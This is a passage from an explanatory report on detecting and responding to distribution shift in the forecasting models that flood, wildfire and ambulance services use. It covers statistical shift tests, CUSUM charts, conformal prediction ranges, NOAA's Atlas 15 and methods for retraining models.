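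| Shadow running | Proposals arrive too late to use, or the trial has not yet included a severe season |

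## Detecting that conditions have shifted

A model can pass all of those tests and still fail a few years later, because conditions keep changing after the service starts using it. Staff can look for signs of change in three places:

| What to watch | Examples | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Heat, humidity, forecast rain | Before the forecast goes out |
| Errors | Gap between the predicted and the actual river level | Hours or days later |
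| Outcomes | Large floods, destroyed homes, deaths | Months later, and too rarely to reveal a trend for decades |

### Comparing new inputs with the training data

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of readings differ by more than chance would explain. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Suppose afternoon humidity fell below 20% on 30% of summer days in the training data and on 45% of recent summer days, and the gap is no wider at any other level of humidity. With 1,000 training days and 100 recent ones, the limit at 5% significance is

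1.36 × √(1/1,000 + 1/100) ≈ 14.3 percentage points

so the 15-point gap counts as a shift.

Real weather data make a shift harder to establish. A service that tested 20 independent variables at 5% each would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes the usual correction, which divides the 5% among the variables. That raises the limit to 19.2 points, and the change in humidity falls below it. Weather also comes in spells. If each spell lasts five days, the 1,100 days carry about as much information as 220 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 32 points even for a single variable.

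Testing one variable at a time can also miss a change in how the variables combine. Suppose 10% of days are hot and 10% are windy, in the old records and now. Heat and wind used to be unrelated, so 1% of days were both hot and windy. If half of the hot days are now windy, 5% of days are both, but separate tests for heat and wind show no change.

The service can detect this kind of shift by training a classifier to tell old days from new ones and testing it on held-out days. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time, and the probability of it getting at least 120 out of 200 right by luck is about 0.3%. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of shift detectors, found that the cases its classifier separated most clearly helped to show what had changed. The service has to remove the date from the data, or the classifier will use it to separate the two periods perfectly.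 It also has to train a new classifier for each new batch of data.

All of these comparisons need weeks or months of new data, but distance from the training data can be calculated for a single day. Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed a way to measure it, the dissimilarity index, in *Predicting into unknown space*. The developer puts all the variables on the same scale, gives more weight to those the model relies on, and measures the distance from the new day to the most similar training day. The index is that distance divided by the average distance between training days. In the paper's example, the two distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

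A high index means the accuracy measured in testing may not apply. The software package *waywiser* (2023) sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile of the index within the training data, plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.2 and 0.4, the cut-off would be 0.7, and a day with an index of 1.07 would be well above it.

The cut-off depends on how the developers split their data. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) explains that a random split gives a very high accuracy, which holds only for conditions close to the training data.

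### When a shift in the inputs is harmless, or not real

A detected shift may not make a model less accurate. *Failing Loudly* describes an altered set of handwritten digits that most detectors flagged, although the digit-reading model was as accurate on them as on the originals. A site's distance from the training data can mislead in the same way. *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (2024) points out that a site can be unusual in a variable that hardly affects the model's predictions.

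Unusual conditions don't prove that the climate has changed, since chance alone can produce a record. Tran, Ivanov and Kim (2023), in *Data reformation*, trained models on older events from 670 river basins and tested them on 12,424 later ones. In 3,810 of these, the flow was significantly higher than anything in the training data. A flood service should treat forecasts for such events with caution, whatever caused the high flow.

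Faulty data can also look like a shift. If a new humidity sensor reads five points too low, a two-sample test may indicate a drier climate. A technician could check the sensor against a second instrument in an afternoon. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, try to separate real changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. They reproduce each kind of change in older data with known outcomes and measure how much the model's performance drops. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally gave better estimates of the model's current accuracy and the benefit of a repair.

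### A running sum of the errors

Input tests cannot detect a relationship shift, such as the one in the paved catchment. The service has to look at the model's errors instead, which it can do with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a method from 1954. Each day it adds the latest error to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative:

S = max(0, yesterday's S + error − allowance)

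Suppose an ambulance service's forecasts are typically wrong by 20 calls a day in either direction. It sets the allowance at 10 calls and the alarm at 80, and on day 4 the true demand rises:

| Day | Actual minus forecast | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | 2 |
| 2 | −18 | 0 |
| 3 | +6 | 0 |
| 4 | +25 | 15 |
| 5 | +30 | 35 |
| 6 | +14 | 39 |
| 7 | +8 | 37 |
| 8 | +38 | 65 |
| 9 | +29 | 84 (alarm) |

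The chart raises the alarm on the sixth day of the change, although no single error reaches 40 calls, which is twice the usual size. It detects only forecasts that are too low, so the service would need another chart to detect forecasts that are too high.

With these settings, and if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chart takes about eight days on average to detect a rise of 20 calls a day and gives a false alarm about once every 340 days. That is tolerable for one city, but a service that ran a chart for each of 100 districts would get a false alarm every three or four days. Errors that come in streaks, as they do in a heatwave, would cause more false alarms.

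The best alarm threshold can also change while the average error stays the same. In *CanadaFireSat* (2025), a wildfire forecasting study, the best probability threshold for flagging a fire was around 0.5 on the validation data but lower on the test data. A service that kept using 0.5 would have performed worse than necessary. Forecasting services should therefore track misses and false alarms separately, as well as the average error.

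### Checking every day without more false alarms

An ordinary statistical test is designed to be run once on a set of data. If a service ran a test at 5% significance on each week's new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Testing all the data so far each week gives a lower chance, because the tests overlap, but it is still well above 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that a service can check as often as it likes. It works in four steps:

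1. Measure the model's error on data held back from training and calculate an upper limit for its true error.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the increase in error that the service is willing to ignore.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower limit for the model's current error, using a formula that stays valid however often anyone checks it.
4. Raise the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

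Suppose a flood model was wrong on 20% of the held-back cases. The upper limit on its error rate might be 22.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm would sound when the lower limit on its error rate in use passed 27.5%. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that the service chooses, such as 5%.

The tolerance keeps the test from flagging harmless shifts, but it is hard to tell by eye which shifts are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and found that moving a digit sideways, arguably the change that looks mildest, hurt the model's performance most.

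The version of the test for gradual change averages the error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a sudden problem. If the flood model was wrong on 20% of its first 1,000 forecasts and on 40% of all later ones, its average error would pass 27.5% only after another 600 forecasts. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any one of them does. This shortens the delay but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, so the service can only set a minimum for the average time between them.

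#### Monitoring as a bet

Conformal test martingales, another family of tests, treat monitoring as a series of bets. The service gives each new day a score, such as the severity of its fire weather, and calculates *p*, the share of days in a reference set with a lower score. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and each day multiplies it by

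1 + η × (p − ½)

where η is a bet chosen before the day's score is known. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 1, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A service that raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how long it monitors.

If fire weather worsens so that *p* is 0.8 every day, a gambler with η = 1 gains 30% a day and takes 12 days to turn $1 into $20. But if bad bets in the quiet years had reduced the dollar to ten cents, it would take 21 days. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) aims to fix this delay. Recent versions of the test compare each day with a fixed reference set and, because that set is only a sample, charge a small penalty on every bet, so the gambler loses money while conditions stay the same.

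Liu and colleagues divide the starting dollar among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different start date, so when a shift comes, a gambler who has just started betting has lost nothing. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier method took a median of 24 observations to detect a shift that came at once and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 observations. When the shift came after 4,000 observations, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 more, while the earlier method needed 245. At one observation a day, 4,000 observations take about 11 years, and an emergency service could realistically go that long before a shift.

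Liu and colleagues also prove that any detector with a lifetime limit on false alarms must take longer to detect a shift as the quiet period before it grows, with the delay increasing at least in proportion to the logarithm of that period's length. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses a related test and gives an upper bound on the delay that grows much faster, roughly with the square root of the quiet period.

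A CUSUM chart does not slow down in this way, but it will eventually give a false alarm. It suits a service that can respond to an alarm with something easy, such as asking an analyst to look at the data. A lifetime limit on false alarms is better when the response is disruptive, such as switching the model off in the middle of a fire season.

Both approaches need adjusting before they will work on weather. Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires independent observations from an unchanging distribution, but summer days are hotter than winter days and one hot day tends to follow another. A service that applied the test to raw temperatures would get an alarm every summer. It should compare each day with the same weeks of earlier years and use observations far enough apart to be nearly independent. This leaves fewer observations, so a shift takes longer to detect.

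### Eight hundred years to see a flood risk double

The most direct evidence of a changed flood risk would be more large floods, but these are too rare to provide it in time. Suppose a town wants to know whether its 1% flood has become a 2% flood. It counts the years in which the river passes the old 1% level. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of noticing a real doubling. If *p*₀ is the old probability and *p*₁ the new one, the normal approximation gives the number of years as

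n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With *p*₀ = 0.01 and *p*₁ = 0.02,

n = (1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14)² / 0.01² ≈ 790 years

The approximation is rough because it treats a small count of floods as a continuous quantity. With 800 years of data, an exact binomial test must set its alarm threshold at 14 floods to keep false alarms below 5%, and it would detect a doubling only 73% of the time. This chance first reaches 80% at about 900 years, then dips below 80% at some longer records because the number of floods needed for an alarm rises in whole numbers. It stays above 80% only from just over 1,000 years. With 50 years of data, the town would need to see three floods, and the chance of detecting a doubling is about 8%.

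This calculation favors the town because it assumes that the old level really had a 1% chance and that the risk doubled all at once. In practice, engineers estimate the 1% level from a short record, and the risk rises gradually.

Pooling many gauges seems to solve the problem. A hundred gauges produce 1,000 gauge-years in a decade, which would be enough if they were independent. They aren't, because one storm can flood dozens of rivers. If ρ is the correlation between any two gauges in whether they flood in a given year, *m* gauges are worth about

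m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred gauges are worth about nine, and the wait is more than a century.

Rivers can also change in opposite directions. Hirsch (2011), in *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management*, found very mixed trends in the size of annual floods, with some strong clusters of rising floods and a strong cluster of falling ones. Pooling data from all the rivers could show no change even if nearly every river had changed.

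Changes in smaller floods show up sooner. By the same formula, it takes about 70 years to notice that a flood with a 10% chance of happening each year now has a 20% chance. However, ordinary floods may change in size without a similar change in the largest ones, especially where winter rain is replacing snowmelt.

### What the earlier signals miss

Emergency services have to rely on a model's inputs and its ordinary errors as early signals, since a CUSUM chart can detect a change in daily errors within a couple of weeks. Together, these signals catch much of what could go wrong, but they leave several gaps.

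The most dangerous failures to miss are those that happen only in extreme conditions. The Swiss flood networks forecast ordinary days well, but their forecasts levelled off in extreme rain. A chart of their daily errors could show no problem for decades, until the worst storm. The distance index might flag that storm because the rain would be far outside the training data, but only once a weather forecast showed it coming. Tests with simulated extremes should therefore continue after the model is in use.

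Comparing averages can also miss a change in variability. In the doctoral thesis *Modelling Wildfire Occurrences and their Present and Future Patterns of Variability*, Keeping (2025) simulated American wildfires in a recent climate and one 2°C warmer. The average number of fires rose, but the variation between years grew faster. An agency that planned for the average would be increasingly short of crews in the worst years. Keeping used a large set of climate simulations because the observed record is too short to cover the full range of possible fire seasons.

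Even a clear shift in the weather is little help in predicting whether a fire will start on a particular day. Xu and colleagues compared conditions before fires started with conditions when none started, and for most variables the two overlapped heavily. A service could detect a real shift towards hotter days and still not know how many more fires to expect.

Monitoring inputs and forecast errors also misses changes in exposure. If a town builds 500 houses on a floodplain, the rain, the river and the forecast accuracy may stay the same, but the next flood will do far more damage. A service can only detect this change by updating its maps of buildings and residents.

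### Late, missing and treated outcomes

Error charts require outcomes, which often arrive late. A river level is known within the hour, but a fire's final size may take weeks, and British Columbia published its review of the heat-dome deaths the year after they happened. If each outcome arrives a month late, a test that needs ten days of data takes at least forty days to raise an alarm.

Late outcomes can also make early scores misleading. Small fires are over in a day, while big ones burn for weeks. If an agency scores its model each week on the fires that have ended, the early scores mostly cover small fires, and a model that badly underestimates big ones will seem accurate. The agency can avoid this by scoring every forecast after the same interval, for example against the fire's growth on the following day, whether or not the fire is out.

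When outcomes are expensive to collect, a service can check a sample. *Failing Loudly* reports that checking between one in 1,000 and one in 100 cases was enough to estimate a model's accuracy well. A service with 100,000 flash-flood forecasts might therefore need to check only a few hundred by telephoning local officials. It should choose the cases at random, because officials are more likely to volunteer that a flood happened than that nothing did. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a method that combines a few true outcomes with many estimated ones and still limits false alarms.

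Records of the worst events are especially likely to be missing or wrong. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) lists broken gauges, floods that stopped observers from taking readings, and data that nobody archived. On 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain, but the archive listed 1.10. NOAA found the error by comparing extreme events with other documents and nearby stations. An automatic test might have missed it, because 1.10 inches is an ordinary amount for a rainy day.

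#### When a stopped fire counts as a false alarm

A successful response can make a good forecast look like a false alarm, so a change in the response can look like a shift in conditions. Suppose a fire model flags 100 fires a year as dangerous, and 60 of them would grow large if nobody intervened. In the first year, crews stop half of the 60, so 30 grow large and the model's measured precision is 30%. In the second year, the agency trusts the model more and sends crews earlier, and they stop 80%. Only 12 fires grow large and measured precision falls to 12%, so the model appears to have got much worse even though it hasn't changed.

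The opposite mistake, missing a real shift, is more dangerous. If drier forests meant that 90 of the 100 flagged fires would grow large without help, and crews now stopped two-thirds of those 90, 30 would still grow large. Precision would be 30%, the same as in the first year, so the chart would show no shift and the agency would not discover the change until a season when it ran out of crews.

Ambulance services have the same problem. If a model marks a caller as critically ill and a fast crew saves the patient, the call looks like a false alarm in records that list only deaths.

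Agencies can reduce the problem by measuring something before the response affects it, such as how fast a fire is spreading when the first crew arrives or a patient's condition when paramedics reach them. They should also record which crews went where and when, so that analysts can compare fires that received similar help, though confounding would still make that comparison imperfect.

### Is stationarity dead?

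Hydrologists have argued since 2008 about what to do when a record is too short to show whether risk is changing. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Stationarity is dead* that engineers had designed water systems throughout the developed world on the assumption that nature fluctuates within fixed limits. They argued that climate change had made that assumption untenable. The stakes are high because, as they pointed out, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure that lasts for decades.

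*If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?* (jfleck, 2009) reports that Gabriele Villarini and colleagues tested peak flows in 50 American rivers and concluded that the end of stationarity was "easier to proclaim" than to prove. This is weak evidence that flood risk is stable, because tests on records of that kind have little chance of detecting even a doubling of the risk of a large flood.

Critics of Milly and colleagues also made a stronger argument that doesn't depend on floods staying the same. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, argued that a simple model with known flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose match with reality is uncertain. A planner who includes a trend has to estimate it, and a bad estimate can do more harm than leaving the trend out.

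Suppose a river's yearly peak has averaged 500 cubic metres a second over fifty years, with a standard deviation of 150. A planner wants to know the average peak fifty years from now. The standard error of a straight-line trend fitted to *n* years is

150 / √(n(n² − 1)/12) ≈ 1.47 cubic metres a second per year

The target date is 75 years after the middle of the record, so the trend's standard error of 1.47 cubic metres a second per year becomes an error of about 110 cubic metres a second by that date. If the true trend is a rise of 1 a year, a planner who ignores it will be 75 too low, which is a smaller error than 110. If the true trend is 2 a year, ignoring it gives an error of 150, so the fitted trend is the better guide. Ignoring the trend and using the fitted one are about equally accurate when the true trend is the same size as its standard error.

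Slow natural swings make fitted trends even less reliable. A river can have several wet decades and then several dry ones with no lasting change, and a line fitted to the dry-to-wet half of a swing will predict an increase that never comes. Koutsoyiannis (2011) argues in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty* that calling a process non-stationary is unjustified unless we know how its statistics will change in future. On this view, a stationary process can still change greatly, and planners should allow for a much wider range of floods. A levee designed on that basis might be as high as one designed for a rising trend.

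The critics are right about trends fitted to a single gauge, but their argument is weaker when the planner has other evidence about the trend. *Interpolation vs. Extrapolation in Flood Forecasting* (Mantilla, Barco and colleagues, 2024) notes that warmer air can hold more water. This gives planners a physical reason to expect heavier downpours before any one gauge shows them. Physics is less help with river floods, which do not always get larger when rainfall increases.

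Building a levee too high wastes money, but building it too low can drown people. A planner who weighed these two mistakes would allow for some increase in flooding even when the evidence for it fell short of 5% significance. An emergency service has an easier task than a levee planner because it can change its forecasts and staffing every season.

### Atlas 15 and the official design storm

American engineers size drains and culverts using official estimates of extreme rain, such as the 24-hour rainfall that has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year. The current estimates come from NOAA Atlas 14, which assumes a stationary climate. Many local design standards and floodplain regulations refer to it, so they rely on the same assumption.

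Its replacement, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption. NOAA describes two volumes. Volume 1 will estimate present-day risk from past observations, accounting for trends in them. Volume 2 will multiply those estimates by adjustment factors from climate models for years up to 2100. If Volume 1 gave 6 inches for a town's 1% storm and the factor for 2070 were 1.15, the 2070 estimate would be 6.9 inches.

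This design answers part of the critics' objection because the future increase comes from climate models instead of a trend fitted to one town's rain gauge. NOAA also pools information across the country to produce estimates for places without gauges. In a pilot for Montana, it published a 90% confidence interval with each estimate. Critics can still object that the climate models may be wrong about local storms. NOAA lets engineers and regulators decide how to use the numbers, so a city could adopt Volume 1 and ignore Volume 2.

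It has been unclear whether Volume 2 of NOAA's Atlas 15 will appear. ASFPM's *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* reported that the Trump administration had paused the contracts for about a month in 2025 and that NOAA had confirmed both volumes. In slides for a presentation that year, however, Smith (2025) of NOAA wrote that the full release would "at this time" have only one volume, with present-day estimates. *Good news for engineers* (2025), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, reported in August that the project was back on track.

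The schedule has also slipped. NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026, but in its May progress report it expected to release them by September. The estimates must then go through a 60-day public review before publication.

The delay matters most where the existing estimates are oldest. NOAA published the Atlas 14 estimates for Illinois and Ohio in 2004 and for Texas in 2018. Until Atlas 15 replaces them, an engineer sizing a storm drain in Illinois will use an official design storm that is more than twenty years old and assumes that extreme rain is not changing.

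## What to do once a shift is found

An engineer in Illinois has to wait for new official rainfall estimates, but an emergency service that runs its own model can respond within days of a shift alarm. The possible responses run from a small correction to switching the model off:

| Response | When it fits | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the probabilities | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | A wrong ranking |
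| Retrain on recent years | The same conditions now lead to different outcomes | Events too rare to appear in a few years |
| Reweight old data | Conditions that used to be rare are now common | Conditions missing from the archive |
| Widen the stated uncertainty | Errors have grown and nobody yet knows why | Misses that cluster on the worst days |
| Hold more in reserve | Demand has become higher or more variable | A fixed budget |
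| Fall back to a simple rule | The model is far outside its data or does worse than the rule | Shortages that any rule would face |

These can overlap. A service might recalibrate this week, hold extra crews for the season and retrain in the winter.

### Correcting the probabilities

The Nanning dispatch model's probabilities were too high in 2025, partly because the share of critical patients had fallen from 35.3% to 24.2%. If critical patients are rarer but otherwise unchanged, the service can correct each prediction by working in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

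new odds = old odds × (0.242/0.758) ÷ (0.353/0.647) ≈ old odds × 0.585

The correction lowers a predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) to 37% (odds of 0.585), and a predicted risk of 80% to 70%. The Nanning model would need a larger correction, because its training also overweighted critical cases.

Recalibration of this kind never changes the order of the patients, so it helps only services that act at a set probability, such as a flood fund with a payout trigger. It also can't fix a flood network whose forecasts have levelled off, because two floods with the same forecast will still have the same forecast after correction.

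### How many years to train on

If the link between conditions and outcomes has changed, the model needs new data. Recent years are more relevant than old ones, but there are fewer of them and they contain fewer disasters.

Suppose a fire agency estimates next year's average number of severe fire-weather days from the last *n* years. The true average rises by half a day each year, and single years vary around it with a standard deviation of five days. The estimate lags the truth by (n + 1)/2 years, so it is too low by 0.25 × (n + 1) days, and chance adds a standard error of 5/√n. The last column gives the probability that the window contains at least one disaster of a kind that has a 5% chance each year:

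| Years used | Error from lag | Error from chance | Combined error | At least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 40% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 40 | 10.3 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 87% |

Five or six years give the best estimate of the average, but a model trained on them would probably never have seen a disaster.

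Studies of other forecasts show the same tension. *Probabilistic Forecasting of the Arctic Sea Ice Edge with Contour Modeling* (2019) compared rolling windows for one part of a sea-ice model and recommended a five-year window. For rainfall forecasts at four European stations, *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that the latest 720 days were close to optimal for two methods. But it warned that rainfall forecasting needs large training sets to include enough extreme days, and the paper's own method used all the data. Restricting the data to the same season did more harm than good, because the sample became too small.

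An agency can avoid choosing a single training period by combining several models. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) combines models trained on one month, three months and one year of data. A fire agency might use five, fifteen and forty years. It should be careful about weighting the models by recent accuracy, because in a run of quiet years the model trained on the shortest period would get most of the weight just before the agency needed the one trained on the longest.

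Recent records also reflect the system's own decisions, so an agency that retrains on them can end up moving crews back and forth, as with the two valleys.

### Giving old records different weights

A service can keep its old data and give some of it more weight. The simplest scheme lowers the weight with age. If each day counts 1% less than the day after it, a day from 100 days ago has 0.37 times the weight of today.

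Developers can also weight past data by weather conditions. Suppose 4 of the 40 Augusts in an archive were dry, and a dry August now has a 30% chance. The developer gives each dry August a weight of 3 and each of the others 0.78, so dry Augusts make up 30% of the weighted data. The weighted archive gives only about as much precision as 28 equally weighted Augusts, and anything odd about one of the four dry ones counts three times. Weighting would not help if none of the 40 had been dry, because there would be no dry Augusts to weight.

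Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that this kind of weighting needs a very accurate estimate of how much more common each condition has become. It also works only if the same conditions still lead to the same outcomes, so it can correct an input shift but not a relationship shift.

### PyroAdapt: finding similar days and learning to rank

Older data can be more relevant than recent data, since today's heatwave may resemble one from ten years ago more than anything last week. In *PYROADAPT*, Jiang and Sun (2026) search the archive for similar conditions, then retrain the model to help an agency decide where to look first each morning. They divide California into 666 cells about 25 km wide and allow the model to flag 34 of them (5%) a day.

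1. **Pretrain.** The team trained a neural network on 972,892 cell-days from 2002–2021, a 20% sample of the archive. The inputs were the previous day's weather, the terrain, the season, the type of landscape and how often the cell had burned in earlier years.
2. **Retrieve.** For each of the 243,090 cell-days in 2022, the software found the five most similar ones in the sample. Without duplicates, this left 363,643 historical cell-days. The search used the weather of 2022 but not its fires.
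3. **Rank.** The software repeatedly took two cells from the same past day, one with fire and one without, and adjusted the network to score the burning cell higher.

Both cells come from the same day because, if the software compared a burning cell in August with a quiet one in January, the network could improve by scoring every cell higher in August. That would not help in choosing between cells on an August morning.

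The team tried three versions of the last step, which differ in the target for the score gap between the burning cell and the quiet one. Direct ranking sets the target at zero. RDPO, adapted from a method for training language models, sets it at the pretrained model's gap. If that gap was −0.4, a new gap of −0.1 meets the target even though the quiet cell still scores higher. Selective ranking uses zero for pairs that the pretrained model ranked in the wrong order and the old gap for the rest.

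The comparison in the table is with a model that continued its original training on the same retrieved data. Each figure is an average of three training runs:

| Method | Average daily recall | Fire cell-days caught | Fire days with nothing caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued original training | 18.70% | 2,866 | 67 |
| Direct ranking | 22.25% | 3,177 | 40 |
| RDPO | 22.11% | 3,167 | 43 |
| Selective ranking | 22.79% | 3,210 | 40 |

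Selective ranking caught 344 more fire cell-days, a 12% gain, with the same number of flags. Its precision was 26%, up from 23%. Recall looks low partly because there were only 34 flags a day, so even a perfect ranking could have caught at most 81% of the 14,760 fire cell-days. The results of the three versions are too close to rank them, and selective ranking's lead over RDPO came almost entirely from one training run.

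One large fire can account for dozens of the 344 cell-days, because a cell counts as burning if the data show fire in it or in a nearby cell. The paper also reports that selective ranking raised recall by 39.7 percentage points for the heaviest-burning 5% of cell-days. But the models could flag different numbers of cells in that comparison, so some of the gain may come from raising more alarms.

Most of the improvement seems to come from ranking rather than retrieval. In a separate test that kept the original training method, recall was 18.44% with retrieved data and 17.90% with a random sample of the same size, a difference that could be due to chance. Ranking added 3.4 to 4.1 points. Jiang and Sun did not try the ranking step on random data in California, so retrieval may matter more when combined with ranking.

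PyroAdapt also has limits that matter for a live service:

- It used the weather of the whole of 2022 before making its first prediction for that year. A service could retrain each week on the latest forecast instead, but the paper did not test this.
- The California results cover one test year. In a smaller test on nine cells around Yosemite over three years, the gains persisted but were small. The chance of ranking a random fire day above a random quiet one rose from 73.1% to 74.3% with selective ranking.
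- The search always returns five neighbours, however distant they are. If 2022 had brought heat and wind with no precedent in the archive, the software would have trained on the nearest unsuitable days without any warning.
- The scores are not probabilities. A service that needed them for a payout trigger would have to calibrate them separately, and a different correction for each region could change which region came first.

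### Widening the stated uncertainty

Before a model is repaired, a service can still report how uncertain its forecasts are. Conformal prediction uses the size of past errors to turn a single forecast into a range. Suppose a flood service has forecasts for 99 days that it held back from training. It sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 40 cm. If today's forecast is 210 cm, the range is 170–250 cm. This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true level, whatever model produced the forecast, provided the new day is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning their order in time makes no difference.

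The same idea can set the size of an evacuation zone. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (2026) found that the usual probability cut-offs covered between 7% and 72% of the area that burned, depending on the model. After the conformal correction, every model covered at least 95%, and the best type of model produced zones 4.2 times smaller than the simplest type did. But a shift breaks exchangeability, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

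Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, simulated a sudden shift equal to one standard deviation of the random noise. Fixed ranges meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered about 84%, while adaptive ranges stayed at about 90%.

#### How the range adapts

The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès changes the target after every forecast. If α is the miss rate the service wants and αₜ is the setting it uses on day *t*, then

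αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − miss)

where *miss* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next range. Each hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss. After ten misses in a row, the setting is 5.5%, and the range is as wide as one that would have covered 94.5% of the held-back errors.

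A larger γ reacts faster but less steadily. With γ at 0.05, three misses in a row push the setting below zero, and the range then covers every possible value. A river forecast with that range is always correct but useless for planning an evacuation.

In tests on stock prices, Gibbs and Candès found that the method kept its coverage near 90% over two-year periods, while fixed ranges failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis.

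#### What the average does not promise

Their guarantee holds whatever happens to the data, but it covers only the long-run miss rate. Over *T* forecasts, that rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

With γ = 0.005, a starting setting of 10% and daily forecasts, the limit is about 50 percentage points after one year and 5 points after ten. A service could therefore miss far more than 10% of the time for an entire season without breaking the guarantee.

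The misses can also cluster on the most dangerous days. A service that missed on the 36 most dangerous days of the year and on no others would have a miss rate of 9.9%, slightly below its target. Quiet periods make this more likely. If every forecast in a calm winter of 100 days were a hit, the setting would rise from 10% to 15%, and the service would start the flood season with narrower ranges than in the autumn. Comparing each day with the same season in earlier years reduces this problem.

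Later versions reduce the delay. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also limits the error over shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts faster while keeping the long-run guarantee. Neither guarantees coverage on a particular day.

Forcing average coverage closer to its target can make daily coverage less accurate. Even a perfect 90% range will miss about 10 times in 100 forecasts, give or take 3, so a rule that required exactly 10 misses would have to widen or narrow the ranges just to correct the count. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that, beyond a certain tightness, this loss of accuracy is unavoidable when conditions have not changed.

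A service might instead want a firm cap on misses, because each miss uses up a reserve crew that takes time to replace. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studied a cap of one miss for every ten forecasts so far, applied after every forecast. The first nine ranges then have to include every possible outcome, so an evacuation planner would have to empty the whole county for each of the first nine fires. Later ranges also have to be wider than normal, even if the planner knows all the probabilities exactly.

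#### Very high confidence

A flood service may want a forecast range that misses the true value only once in 1,000 days. The ordinary method needs at least 999 held-back days for that, and with fewer it returns an infinite range. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) reports this problem for the river Aare in Bern, where even 15 years of held-back data gave infinite ranges at 99.99% confidence.

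Their remedy fits a curve to the largest errors and extends it. In the simplest version, if 5% of errors are larger than *u*, the error that only a share *p* will exceed is

u + (σ/ξ) × ((0.05/p)^ξ − 1)

where σ sets the scale of the large errors and ξ how quickly they become rarer. With *u* = 50 cubic metres a second, σ = 20 and ξ = 0.2, the margin is about 169 at 99.9% confidence and 297 at 99.99%. The team then adds a safety allowance for errors in the fitted curve. Tested on 38 years of the Aare, its ranges were finite and met their targets at the highest levels of confidence.

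The method loses its exact guarantee when it extends a curve beyond the data. The team also left out all data after 1999 because of a major shift in the river's behaviour. This makes the test cleaner, but a service in Bern has to forecast the river after the shift, and the results don't show how well the ranges would work for those years.

### Holding more in reserve

A wider range is useful only if it changes what the service does, which usually means keeping more crews or vehicles ready. The right number depends on how bad it is to run short compared with how much an idle unit costs.

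Suppose a missing ambulance costs nine times as much as an idle one. Adding one more is worthwhile as long as

9 × P(demand exceeds the number held) > 1 × P(demand does not exceed it)

The two sides are equal when the probability of having enough is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so the service should stock to the 90th percentile of demand. The ratio of nine depends partly on a judgement about the monetary value of a death.

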